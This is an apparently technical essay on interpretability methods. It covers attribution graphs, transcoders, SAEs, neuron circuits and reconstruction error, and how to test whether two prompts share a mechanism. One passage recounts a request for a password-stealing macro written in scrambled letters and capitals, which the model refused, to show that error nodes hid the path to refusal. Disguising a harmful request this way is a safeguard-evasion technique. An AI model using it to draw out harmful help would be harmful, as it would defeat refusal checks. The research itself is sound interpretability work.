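In the Aunt Sally example, the likely mechanism is an induction head, which attends to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token. In a hypothetical second story, the model predicts "Sally" because she is the only person the narrator could be calling, and a head might find the name by its meaning rather than by a repeated word. The graph could contain the same edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, so the prompts would seem to share a mechanism even though the heads find the name differently.

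Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" led back to a latent that fires on tokens following "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. They then found three latents that seem to mark the correct option. Interventions confirmed that these latents matter, but much of the mechanism remains a guess.

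An arithmetic question with the answer B might therefore have nearly the same graph as the history question, hiding the difference between their mechanisms. Two history questions with the answers B and C would have different letter latents, so their graphs would differ even if the model chose both answers in the same way. Perturbing latents doesn't necessarily help, because Ameisen and colleagues also kept the attention patterns fixed in their perturbation experiments.

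To explain an attention pattern, researchers can attribute the attention score to pairs of latents. The score for attending from position $d$ to position $s$ is $x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s$, the quantity that ACC++ splits into channels. If latents $i$ and $j$ have activations $a_i$ and $a_j$ and contribute directions $v_i$ and $v_j$ at the two positions, this pair adds

$$a_i\,a_j\; v_i^\top \Omega\, v_j$$

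to the score. For "Aunt Sally", an important pair might be "the current token is 'Aunt'" and "the previous token was 'Aunt'". The difficulty is the number of pairs. With 100 latents at each position there are 10,000 pairs for every head, before considering any other positions.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between latents and adds the results to attribution graphs. Another approach replaces attention with a sparse dictionary as well. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which a team at Fudan University has added nodes for attention. These nodes should make some hidden steps visible, but they also come from a learned approximation, so they could have the same distortions as other latents.

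A single edge can also depend on many attention heads, which makes circuits harder to compare. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives an example from GPT-2 in which more than forty heads were needed to account for 80% of the attribution. After further training to make the model's attention sparse, five were enough. Over ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads on average to account for 90%. The extra training makes comparisons easier, but it also changes the model, so circuits found in the sparse version might not exist in the original.

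### Transcoders against SAEs

Several studies have found that transcoders for a single MLP block are better than SAEs trained on the block's output. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) had a language model describe each latent, then used the description to predict which texts activate it. For Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents and 32 active per token, the predictions were 79% accurate for transcoders and 70% for SAEs.

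Transcoders didn't outperform SAEs on every measure. When Paulo and colleagues replaced the real MLP output with the dictionary's output, the model's loss rose by 1.23% with the transcoder and 1.10% with the SAE. A skip transcoder, which adds a linear connection from the block's input to its output, reduced the increase to 0.73%. According to Shi and colleagues, published comparisons of sparsity and accuracy give conflicting results on whether transcoders or SAEs do better.

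A latent can be easy to describe without being faithful to the model, and Paulo and colleagues ran no circuit experiments. They found about as much feature absorption in transcoders as in SAEs, though the results were noisy. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, however, reports no splitting or absorption in its transcoders under standard training. Until someone resolves this disagreement, it would be unwise to assume that switching to transcoders solves either problem.

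A test with known answers gives stronger evidence. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP block, of which only 8 can be active per token. Most of these neurons have a clear meaning, so they can serve as the units a good dictionary should find. They then trained a transcoder and an SAE, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active, on one block.

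For each neuron, Korznikov and colleagues found the latent whose output direction was most similar to the neuron's. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also had about a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error. It still did better when they changed the number of active latents or used BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs, which suggests that its advantage didn't come only from having the same design as the block it imitates.

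This is good evidence that training on a computation finds its parts better than training on its output does, but it covers only one block of a small model and doesn't test residual-stream SAEs or CLTs. Even with the right number of latents and the right sparsity, the transcoders' average similarity was only just above 0.7, which other studies use as the minimum for a match, so a substantial share of neurons probably had no good match.

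### Transcoder latents that are nearly neurons

If a transcoder's best latents just copy neurons, researchers might do better to use the neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, by Shabalin and Piotrowski, examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, looking for latents whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of one neuron. In late layers, these latents were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for about half or more of all activations in most models. In the last third of layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one transcoder. In early layers, they made up a third or less.

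The latents that resemble neurons were also more likely to recur across training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. When each transcoder had 32,000 latents, about 9,800 recurred in the other run, and 7,600 of these resembled neurons. Increasing the number of latents about thirtyfold, to a million, little more than doubled the number that recurred, to 22,000. About half of those resembled neurons.

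The alignment between the full transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP block's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The latents that resemble neurons reached the same value on their own, while all the others together reached only about 0.05. In a separate test on addition in Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of latents that match known arithmetic neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

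This may explain some of the seed dependence in measured sharing. In the TopK transcoders, many latents that don't resemble neurons stayed fairly close to their random starting directions. If two circuits differ mainly in such latents, the difference may come from the random initialization. However, most active latents in a JumpReLU transcoder moved far from their starting directions whether or not they resembled neurons, so this explanation doesn't fit every dictionary.

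Transcoders seem to detect some things that neurons miss. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent fired most strongly on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Transcoders also reconstruct the MLP output more accurately. But after Shabalin and Piotrowski added a small linear correction, a model using only its most active neurons matched the original model's predictions more closely than one using transcoders. Part of what transcoders reconstruct may therefore have little effect on what the model does.

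### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than latents to account for subject-verb agreement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons used the wrong units. An MLP block first computes a long vector of neuron activations, then mixes them into a shorter output vector. Earlier work treated the coordinates of that output vector as neurons. Using the activations from before this mixing made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

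Scoring neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients closed the remaining gap with SAEs. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear ones that give the same result on the prompt. With this method, keeping about 200 neurons active and setting the rest to their average activations preserved the model's behaviour almost perfectly. Setting those 200 to their averages instead removed the behaviour almost completely. The neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as those made from SAE latents.

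Arora and colleagues also traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found 257 neurons with a large effect and selected 23 with clear descriptions. These fell into the same six groups, including one for Texas, that Lindsey and colleagues had found with a CLT in a different model. Changing the activations of the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. So researchers can sometimes find an intermediate step without training a dictionary, although here they knew which step to look for.

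Neurons have a large advantage for comparing prompts because they come with the model. Two research groups studying the same model will always have the same list, and there is no reconstruction error. The earlier report by Ameisen and colleagues that transcoders clearly beat neurons is less decisive than it seems, because they set weakly active neurons to zero in the comparison. Arora and colleagues point out that they didn't try their tracing method on the full set of neurons.

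But neurons can still make different mechanisms look shared, because many of them respond to several features. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP block with 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192 neurons of their sparse MLP. Each ordinary neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One responded to body parts and expressions of time, among other things. Finding such a neuron in two circuits is weak evidence that they share a feature. Strong activations are better evidence, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found them about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder latents, while weaker ones were harder.

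Nor do neurons make overlap high, since Li and Subramani found even less reuse with neurons than with SAE latents.

The best unit therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know. Residual-stream SAEs are suited to testing whether two prompts contain the same information at some layer. Per-layer transcoders or neurons are safer than a CLT for studying a step inside the MLP blocks, because neither lets an early unit stand in for a later one. Strongly active neurons are a sensible starting point in late layers, while transcoders are more useful in early layers or for narrow features such as particular phrases. A CLT is the easiest to read, which makes it good for finding candidate mechanisms, but a step missing from its graph may still be present in the model.

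## How reconstruction error hides shared and separate computation

A step missing from a graph may be in the reconstruction error. Circuits include this error only as error nodes, which researchers can't label as they would a latent. Comparing latents can therefore miss computation that two prompts share, or computation that differs between them.

### What the error contains

Some of the error comes from features that have no latent. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of it to dictionaries that are too small to learn every concept the model might represent. Rare features are the most likely to be missing, because a latent that rarely fires does little to reduce the training loss. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with 3,200 true features, some far more frequent than others. The dictionaries had 3,200 latents and explained about 71% of the variance, but only 7 to 9%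 of the features had a closely matching latent. Nearly all of these features were among the most frequent.

The error also contains structure that a short list of directions can't express well. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, suggest that activations may have a dense component as well as sparse features. Random Gaussian noise is an extreme case of dense structure. Based on the scaling exponents that Shi and colleagues cite, doubling a dictionary's width lowers the error by about 3% on such noise, compared with about 16% on activations from GPT-2 small. Curved features are also hard to express with a few directions. If a model represents a running count of characters along a curve, each latent can cover only a short stretch of that curve.

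Even a latent for the right feature can have the wrong strength. Suppose a feature has strength $a$ and its latent has activation $z$. With a sparsity penalty of weight $\lambda$, training minimises

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

If $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the latent fires at 0.9 and a tenth of the feature is left in the error. TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries have less of this shrinkage, but Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions were still about 10% shorter than the activations.

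The encoder can also choose a poor set of latents. When Engels and colleagues replaced it with a slower search that used the same number of latents, the unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%. These errors affect overlap less than missing features do, because a latent that fires a little too weakly will usually still be in the circuit.

### Why the outputs match anyway

A local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly on the prompt it was built for, however poor the dictionary is, because the error nodes correct the CLT's reconstruction errors. If the dictionary had no latents, it would predict zero, and the error nodes would supply the whole output of every MLP block. The local replacement model would still match the original, but its graph would contain only tokens, error nodes and outputs.

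Leaving out the error nodes gives a more informative test. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had an L0 of 88 and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers. Without error nodes, the substitute model matched the original model's top next token on only 50% of test prompts. The test used prompts that the original model completes correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on easier text.

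An error of 11.5% can have such a large effect because errors compound. Each layer's error changes the input to later layers, so the CLT runs on activations unlike those it was trained on. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, nearly twice as high.

These percentages also don't measure how much of the computation is missing. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split a model's vectors for various concepts into two components. One component, made up of directions that strongly affect which words the model is likely to produce, accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping this component between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the other component did so in 5%. The experiment did not involve a dictionary's error, and nobody seems to have replicated it. But it suggests that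 an error of 11.5% could contain anywhere from very little to most of what matters on a prompt.

Estimates of a model's "dark matter", the part that dictionaries leave unexplained, are hard to compare. Shi and colleagues point out that some researchers measure the variance of activations, while others measure influence along the paths of a graph or count the prompts they can explain. Using the last measure, Lindsey and colleagues judged that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried in Haiku. Published circuits therefore come disproportionately from prompts on which the dictionary works well.

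### How the error changes measured overlap

Suppose the model uses 10 features on each of two prompts. Both prompts share four generic features, for things like format and position. The other six are specific to each prompt, so the true overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. If the dictionary has no latents for five of the six specific features on each prompt, those five go into the reconstruction error, and each measured circuit has only 5 latents, 4 of which are shared. The overlap rises to 4/6, or 0.67. If all the specific features are in the error, the two measured circuits are identical.

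This bias is probably common, because generic features by definition appear in more text than specific ones. A dictionary that learns frequent features first will tend to capture the features prompts share and miss the ones that distinguish them.

The error can also make a shared mechanism look separate, especially when one of the prompts is unusual. Suppose two prompts each have 10 features and share 8, so the true overlap is again 0.67. If the dictionary captures all 10 features on the first prompt but only 2 on the second, both of them shared, the measured overlap is 2/10, or 0.2.

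Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt on which this could happen. They asked Haiku, in scrambled letters and capitals, to write an office macro for stealing passwords, and it refused. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so it was impossible to trace the inputs to the refusal latents at the end of the prompt. They suggest this isn't surprising, since the prompt is so unlike ordinary text.

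This graph and one for the same request in plain English might both contain the refusal latents, but only the plain-English graph would show the steps from the words to the refusal. Comparing them wouldn't show whether the model recognises the request in the same way both times or refuses the scrambled version merely because it looks suspicious.

Counting error nodes as units doesn't solve the problem. An error node's label gives only its layer and position, but the node is a vector that can point in a different direction on every prompt. Suppose two circuits have 10 latents each and share 2 of them, an overlap of 2/18, or 0.11. If both circuits also have error nodes at the same six layers and positions, counting those nodes as shared raises the overlap to 8/24, or 0.33, even if the error vectors have nothing in common.

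### A bound on sharing

It is more honest to treat the error as unknown and calculate how much it could change the result. Suppose latents carry 80% of the influence in each of two graphs, and 60% of that influence goes through shared latents. The shared latents then account for $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ of the total. The remaining 20% goes through the error, which could be entirely different on the two prompts or entirely the same, so the true sharing could be anywhere from 48% to 68%.

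More generally, if latents carry a fraction $c$ of the influence and a fraction $s$ of that is shared, the true sharing $S$ satisfies

$$cs \;\le\; S \;\le\; cs + (1 - c).$$

The width of this range is $1 - c$, so it depends only on how much of the influence the latents carry. With $s$ still at 60%, the CLT's replacement score of 0.61 would give a range of 37% to 76%.

Even this range is too narrow if a feature can be captured by a latent on one prompt and left in the error on the other, as in the example of the unusual prompt. In the 80% case, 32% of each graph's influence runs through latents that aren't shared. The first graph's error could match some of the second graph's unshared latents, and vice versa. Each match could add as much as 20 percentage points, so the upper limit would be 88% rather than 68%.

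The bound also depends on the latents correctly separating the model's features. If latents split or merge features, the true overlap could fall above or below the range. Influence in a graph is also only an estimate of what affects the model's output, so the bound is best used as a warning about the limited precision of overlap scores.

### Removing the error from a circuit

Marks and colleagues tested how much the error matters by removing error nodes from their circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The SAE errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how much of its performance any circuit could recover. Removing the error nodes for the MLP and attention outputs did less damage.

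This difference makes sense because an error in the residual stream can remove information from every earlier layer, while an error in one MLP block's output affects only what that block adds.

The model depended on the latents as well as the error, since Marks and colleagues could eliminate its performance by ablating only a few nodes from the circuit, even with every error node left in place. Error nodes also accounted for less of the total effect in their circuits when the SAEs were better, which suggests that some of the problem will shrink as dictionaries improve.

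Preliminary experiments from 2025 tested the role of error nodes in a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, on agreement across a relative clause. Replacing the last token's residual-stream errors with their average values in all but the final two layers left only 13% of performance. Restoring about 25 latents around layers 18 and 19 to their normal activations brought performance back to roughly 80%. Much of the effect of errors in earlier layers therefore seems to pass through latents in the dictionary. The model may build these features gradually over several layers, with the SAEs detecting them only once they are complete, or the error may contain separate features that feed into them.

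Two prompts could activate the same latents at layer 18 after very different computation in earlier layers. The shared latents would then be good evidence that the model represents the same information for both prompts, but not that it computes that information in the same way.

### Whether the error is just noise

Engels and colleagues found that much of the SAE error can be predicted from the activations. Such error could bias a comparison between prompts, while random error might add noise without much bias. They ran 300 passages through Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, recorded the activations and SAE errors, and fitted a linear map to predict the errors from the activations. On activations not used for fitting, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. A separate linear fit to the error's squared length explained between 70% and 95%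 of its variance.

Missing features would produce this pattern. If the dictionary has no latent for a feature, that feature's component stays in the error whenever the feature is present, and a linear map can largely recover the component from the activation. Shrinkage would also make the error predictable, but the predicted error would then point in almost the same direction as the activation. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.5, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

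Larger SAEs mostly had high reconstruction error in the same contexts as smaller ones, which is the more worrying result for circuits. A wider dictionary should reduce the error on both prompts, but it probably won't change which prompt has the larger error. Repeating the comparison at several widths could therefore give the same misleading answer each time.

Greater width may not remove the error even in the long run. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the unexplained fraction of variance for a dictionary with $n$ latents:

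$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}.$$

This is about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million, with an extrapolated lower limit of 18.6%. That limit could be wrong for much wider dictionaries or other training methods.

At a fixed L0, the part of that layer's error that the linear map couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as SAE width increased. This part seems to contain fewer features that a larger SAE could learn. Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on this part and another on the predictable part. The first left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the second, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret.

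I would not put too much weight on a difference of five percentage points from one pair of SAEs, but the two parts also behaved differently in other tests. Both increased the model's prediction loss, each roughly in proportion to its size. Shi and colleagues add that the predictable error need not consist of interpretable features, and that the unpredictable part may not consist only of structure that SAEs can't learn.

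According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than a random change of the same size. Gurnee called such errors pathological. If that were right, SAEs would seem to omit the information that matters most for the model's predictions.

Later work has weakened this conclusion. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared SAE errors with a more realistic baseline, which uses the difference between two random activations instead of a completely random direction. Against this baseline, the effect of the errors no longer looked abnormally large. Lee (2024) explains that an earlier baseline of this type was flawed because it subtracted the original activation, which the new one does not use.

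The choice of baseline matters because a completely random direction probably lies mostly where the model's activations hardly vary, so changes along it may have little effect on the model. SAE errors seem to affect the model about as much as other plausible changes of the same size. That is reassuring about SAE training, but the errors still aren't safe to ignore in a circuit, because a plausible change to an activation can change the model's answer.

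### Ablating latents while the error stays fixed

When researchers ablate latents, they usually hold the reconstruction error fixed, so whatever the error contains still reaches later layers. Ablating a shared latent therefore may not show whether it matters on both prompts.

Suppose a feature has strength 1 on a prompt, and its latent reconstructs 0.6 of that, leaving 0.4 in the error. Setting the latent to zero still leaves 0.4 of the feature in the activation. If a later neuron needs only 0.3 to fire, it still fires, the answer stays the same, and the latent looks unnecessary.

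On a second prompt, the same latent might reconstruct 0.9 of the feature and leave 0.1 in the error. Ablating the latent would then silence the neuron. The model uses the feature for the same next step on both prompts, but the experiment would suggest that it does so only on the second.

This may be one reason why Ameisen and colleagues often needed to reverse a latent's sign rather than set it to zero. Reversal changes the first prompt's total from 1 to $-0.6 + 0.4 = -0.2$, which is enough to silence the neuron. On the second prompt, the total becomes $-0.9 + 0.1 = -0.8$. The same intervention is much stronger on the second prompt, and a strongly negative value may have side effects that the feature's absence would not.

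Error nodes in later layers can cause a similar problem. They contain whatever the dictionary missed there during the normal run, including anything the model computed from the feature. If an experimenter keeps these nodes at their recorded values, later layers receive results that the ablation should have removed. Recomputing the later errors from the changed activations avoids this, but the part of the feature in the error at the ablated layer still reaches later layers.

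The error nodes in a local replacement model always stay fixed because they have no inputs. Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbations in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation explains why the sizes of the effects diverged so much, but fixed errors probably contribute too.

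A fixed error can also distort the specificity gap. Suppose removing a task's own mechanism would lower accuracy by 60 points, while ablating other tasks' circuits lowers it by 25, so the true gap is 35. If the error preserves enough information that ablating the task's own latents lowers accuracy by only 30 points, the measured gap is 5. A researcher could easily take this as a sign that the tasks share a mechanism.

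Ablating the reconstruction error as well would remove the information hidden in it, but the results from Pythia-70M show why this is a poor solution for residual-stream SAEs. If the model then fails, it might be because it lost the feature under test or because it lost something unrelated.

In the agreement circuits, ablating a few latents destroys performance even with the error left in place. The error therefore isn't enough on its own, and the result is good evidence that those latents matter. A null result is much weaker evidence that the ablated latents don't matter. In Li and Subramani's null result on the name task, for example, the fixed error could have supplied some of the information that the 256 ablated latents normally carry.

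## Checks on a claim that circuits are shared or separate

Combining several checks gives better evidence of whether two prompts share a mechanism, because each check misses different errors. Neither an overlap score nor a single ablation is conclusive on its own.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Group latents by role, then compare groups | Splitting; chains of near-duplicate latents | Merged latents; computation the dictionary omits; biased grouping |
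| Compare latents' directions and effects | Splitting; absorption; merged latents | Computation the dictionary omits |
| Repeat with other dictionaries and with neurons | Results that depend on one width, sparsity, seed or type | Errors common to all the dictionaries |
| Ablate one task's circuit and test the other task | Shared latents that don't matter; different latents that serve both tasks | The difference between a shared algorithm and shared general-purpose parts |
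| Perturb the model and compare with the graph | Connections and steps that exist only in the dictionary | Changes in attention, if the experimenter fixes it; effects many layers later |

### Grouping latents by role

If splitting has given two prompts different latents for the same feature, a researcher can group latents with the same function and compare the groups. Ameisen and colleagues form such groups, called supernodes, to make single graphs readable. Depending on the claim they want to illustrate, they group latents that fire in similar contexts, affect the output similarly or have similar edges. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried grouping latents automatically, using decoder vectors or the graph's edges, but no method covered every grouping they needed.

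The edge from a group $S$ to a group $T$ is a weighted average:

$$A_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} e_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{s \to t}}{\sum_{t \in T} e_t},$$

where $A'_{s \to t}$ is the share of latent $t$'s input that comes from latent $s$, and $e_t$ is the share that comes from outside $t$'s own group. Suppose $T$ has two latents. One gets 80% of its input from outside the group, including 40% from $S$. The other gets 20% from outside, including 10% from $S$. The edge is $(0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.1)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.34$. This number hides the fact that $S$ matters four times as much to one latent as to the other, which is the kind of information that grouping loses.

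Grouping also gives the researcher a lot of discretion. In the earlier example of splitting, two circuits of 10 latents had an overlap of 0.25. They had four latents in common and four pairs of variants, and each circuit also had two unrelated latents. Grouping each pair of variants raises the overlap to 8/12, or 0.67. If the researcher decides that the unrelated latents also play matching roles, the overlap becomes 1. Labels can easily be broad enough to allow this. A group called "word that begins with D" would match "digital" on one prompt with "data" on another, while a group called "digital" would not.

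The researcher could fix the grouping rule before computing any overlap, and whoever assigns the groups could work without knowing which prompt each latent came from. The researcher could also apply the rule to two unrelated prompts to check whether it makes any two circuits look alike.

### Automated grouping

A fixed procedure for grouping latents makes the discretion involved easier to inspect. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group latents by their responses to a few extra prompts. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model picks out the main concepts and writes four or five probe prompts with similar wording but different content. Birardi and Paulo then record where each latent fires most strongly on each probe.

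Fixed thresholds sort the latents into four roles. Some latents detect one word, others detect a family of related words, and others fire diffusely across a phrase that expresses a relation. The rest are "say X" latents, which lie in the later half of the network and peak on words like "is" just before X. One latent seemed to respond to "is" on the Dallas prompt, but on the probes it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", always shortly before "capital", so it counts as a "say capital" latent. Latents with the same role and name form a supernode.

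For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, this procedure placed 458 of 1,182 latents in eight supernodes. The resulting graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A hand-labelled graph used only 21 latents and scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement.

Birardi and Paulo also tested whether the groups affect the model's output, using 44,596 interventions. On a prompt about one state, they suppressed the latents for that state and amplified those for another, then checked whether the model named the other state's capital. It did so for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. When they used random latents instead, with the same number in each layer, the success rate was 0.7%. A second control used the latents with the most influence in the graph, up to the same total influence as the labelled groups, and succeeded for 4.2%. The procedure worked about as well for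 book authors (77.8%) but less well for company founders (41.7%) and the painters of pictures (18.9%).

These are best-case figures, because a pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of city, state and capital latents worked, and the experimenters searched for an amplification strength when the default failed. The random control also had several attempts and the same search, so the difference between the figures and the control is still convincing. When Dallas was the target, automated groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states and hand-labelled groups for 38. But the hand labels covered only the Dallas graph, so both versions used automated groups for the other state.

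Some successful interventions are better evidence of sharing than others. If amplifying only the "Texas" latents on a prompt about Oakland makes the model say "Austin", the step from state to capital probably works the same way on both prompts. Getting the same answer by amplifying the "say Austin" latents reveals nothing about how the model normally finds it.

However, a program that matches names would count "say Austin" and "say Sacramento" as different, even though they play the same role. Replacing the names with general terms such as "say the capital" would fix this. This change matters most in late layers. When Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas graph with one for Oakland, the latents that carried over came from layer 6 on average, and those that did not came from layer 16.

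Other grouping rules can also bias the overlap. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model groups the 50 most influential latents, assigns the rest in batches and then refines the result. The model is instructed to prefer specific labels, especially names that recur, to broad categories, which would tend to lower the overlap between prompts about different people. It is also instructed to leave grammatical latents ungrouped unless they are central to the prompt. This removes some of the background that most prompts share, but it could also remove the latents that matter for a word like "during".

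### Grouping by causes and effects

Another approach is to measure both what activates a latent and what it does, since its role depends on both. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each unit two profiles on each prompt. The input profile estimates how much each earlier token contributed to the unit's activation. The output profile estimates how much the unit contributed to the score of each likely next token. These profiles capture influences that a list of strongly activating words might miss. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain the firing of neurons in the first three layers, but not in later ones.

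If two units' input profiles have a cosine similarity of $a$ on some prompt and their output profiles have a similarity of $b$, the units' overall similarity on that prompt is the harmonic mean

$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

with negative values of $a$ or $b$ set to zero. If $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, then $s$ is only 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two units that respond to the same words but have different effects therefore tend to stay apart. With 16 groups on a set of questions about state capitals, 0.1% of the pairs within groups had entirely opposite effects on the output. A standard clustering method (k-means) gave 14.4%.

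This still leaves room for the researcher's discretion, since Arora and colleagues choose the number of groups by hand. The groups also aren't sharply distinct. Their silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64.

The method would also need a change before it could detect splitting. It averages $s$ over the prompts on which both units appear in the circuit, and sets the similarity to zero if there are no such prompts. Two latents that have split by context may never appear together, so their similarity would be zero even if they did the same thing. They could end up in one group only through other units that resemble both. Arora and colleagues used neurons, which no dictionary has split, but someone using latents would have to compare profiles from different prompts. This is fairly easy for output profiles,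 given a common list of next tokens, but input profiles would need a way to match words between the prompts.

### Comparing directions and effects

With only a few latents, a researcher can skip the grouping and compare their decoder vectors directly. Two latents with nearly the same decoder vector are probably variants of one feature, though they could still respond to it for different reasons. Low similarity is less informative, because an absorbing latent, such as the one for "short", can supply the general feature even if its decoder vector points mostly in another direction.

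It is therefore better to add up what all the active latents contribute along the direction of interest, $p$:

$$c(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot p).$$

If a general latent contributes 1 along the direction $p$ on one prompt and an absorbing latent contributes 1 on the other, the totals match even though the prompts share no latent. The difficulty is finding $p$, although labels make this easy for the first letter of a word. For an output word, the model's final matrix provides a direction, but two prompts that lead to "during" will both have a large component along it whatever their mechanisms, so the test is informative only for an intermediate step.

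A search based on effects could find absorption without a known direction. Suppose the absorbing latent writes both "short" and "starts with S", while the general latent writes only "starts with S". A second dictionary at a nearby layer has a separate latent for each feature. Ablating the absorbing latent changes both latents in the second dictionary, for effects of $(1, 1)$, while ablating the general latent changes only "starts with S", for effects of $(0, 1)$. The cosine similarity of these effects is 0.71. A program could therefore look for absorption by searching for pairs of latents that never fire together but have similar effects.

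An attempt to find absorption this way with Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-2B did not work reliably. Some of the pairs of latents it returned had no apparent connection. Others had not fired together in about a million prompts, but did on a prompt written to make them do so. Latents for single tokens also caused problems. For example, latents for "Barack" and "Obama" never fire on the same token but may well have similar effects. If the method had worked, the similarity scores should have formed two clusters, one for absorption and one for everything else. They did not, and convincing examples of absorption appeared at both ends of the range.

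This check can also fail if the second dictionary has the same absorption as the first. Ablating the "short" latent then changes only the second dictionary's "short" latent, and ablating the general latent changes only the second dictionary's general latent. The effects are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which have a similarity of zero. Since training favours absorption, two dictionaries trained in the same way may often share it. A Matryoshka SAE might be a better second dictionary. Another option is to measure effects on the model's own activations and output.

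Although a blind search fails, researchers can still compare the effects of latents when two circuits differ in only a few of them. They can inspect every candidate pair and swap one latent for the other, which would be impossible for a whole dictionary.

### Repeating the comparison

A result that depends on one dictionary should change with another, so the comparison needs repeating with several widths, sparsities and seeds, and with both per-layer transcoders and a CLT. But a raw overlap from one dictionary is hard to compare with a raw overlap from another. Two reference pairs would give the numbers a scale. One reference is a pair of prompts that the model almost certainly handles the same way, such as two versions of a sentence with different names. The other is a pair of unrelated prompts. The overlap in question can then be expressed as

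$$r = \frac{J - J_{\text{unrelated}}}{J_{\text{same}} - J_{\text{unrelated}}}.$$

Suppose a narrow dictionary gives an overlap of 0.50 for the pair under test, 0.60 for the similar pair and 0.10 for the unrelated pair. A wide dictionary gives 0.25, 0.30 and 0.05. The overlap has halved, but $r$ is 0.8 in both cases, so the drop is no reason to think the mechanisms differ.

If $r$ falls as the dictionary widens, the wide dictionary may have captured a real difference, or it may only have split features by context. Swapping latents is then a better test than adding a third width.

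The overlap measured on neurons is a baseline for the overlap measured on latents. If it is low for both, the dictionary can't be the only reason. If it is high for neurons but low for latents, either the latents have split or the neurons respond to several features.

The same check applies to the tracing method. Li and Subramani found very different circuits for the same task with integrated gradients and RelP, but in Gemma-2-2B the two methods' scores for circuit consistency and specificity were strongly correlated (0.92 for Reuse@50% and 0.87 for the specificity gap). A comparison between tasks can therefore be more reproducible than the list of units in either circuit.

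An error that all the dictionaries have in common, such as absorption of the same feature, would survive every repetition.

### Ablating one circuit and testing the other task

If two tasks depend on the same mechanism, ablating one task's circuit should damage both. But removing almost any large set of units does some damage, so Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of the same size and, where it applies, the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. They define the circuit's necessity as

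$$\frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{normal accuracy}}.$$

If the model normally gets 90% of questions right, 80% without the random set and 35% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5.

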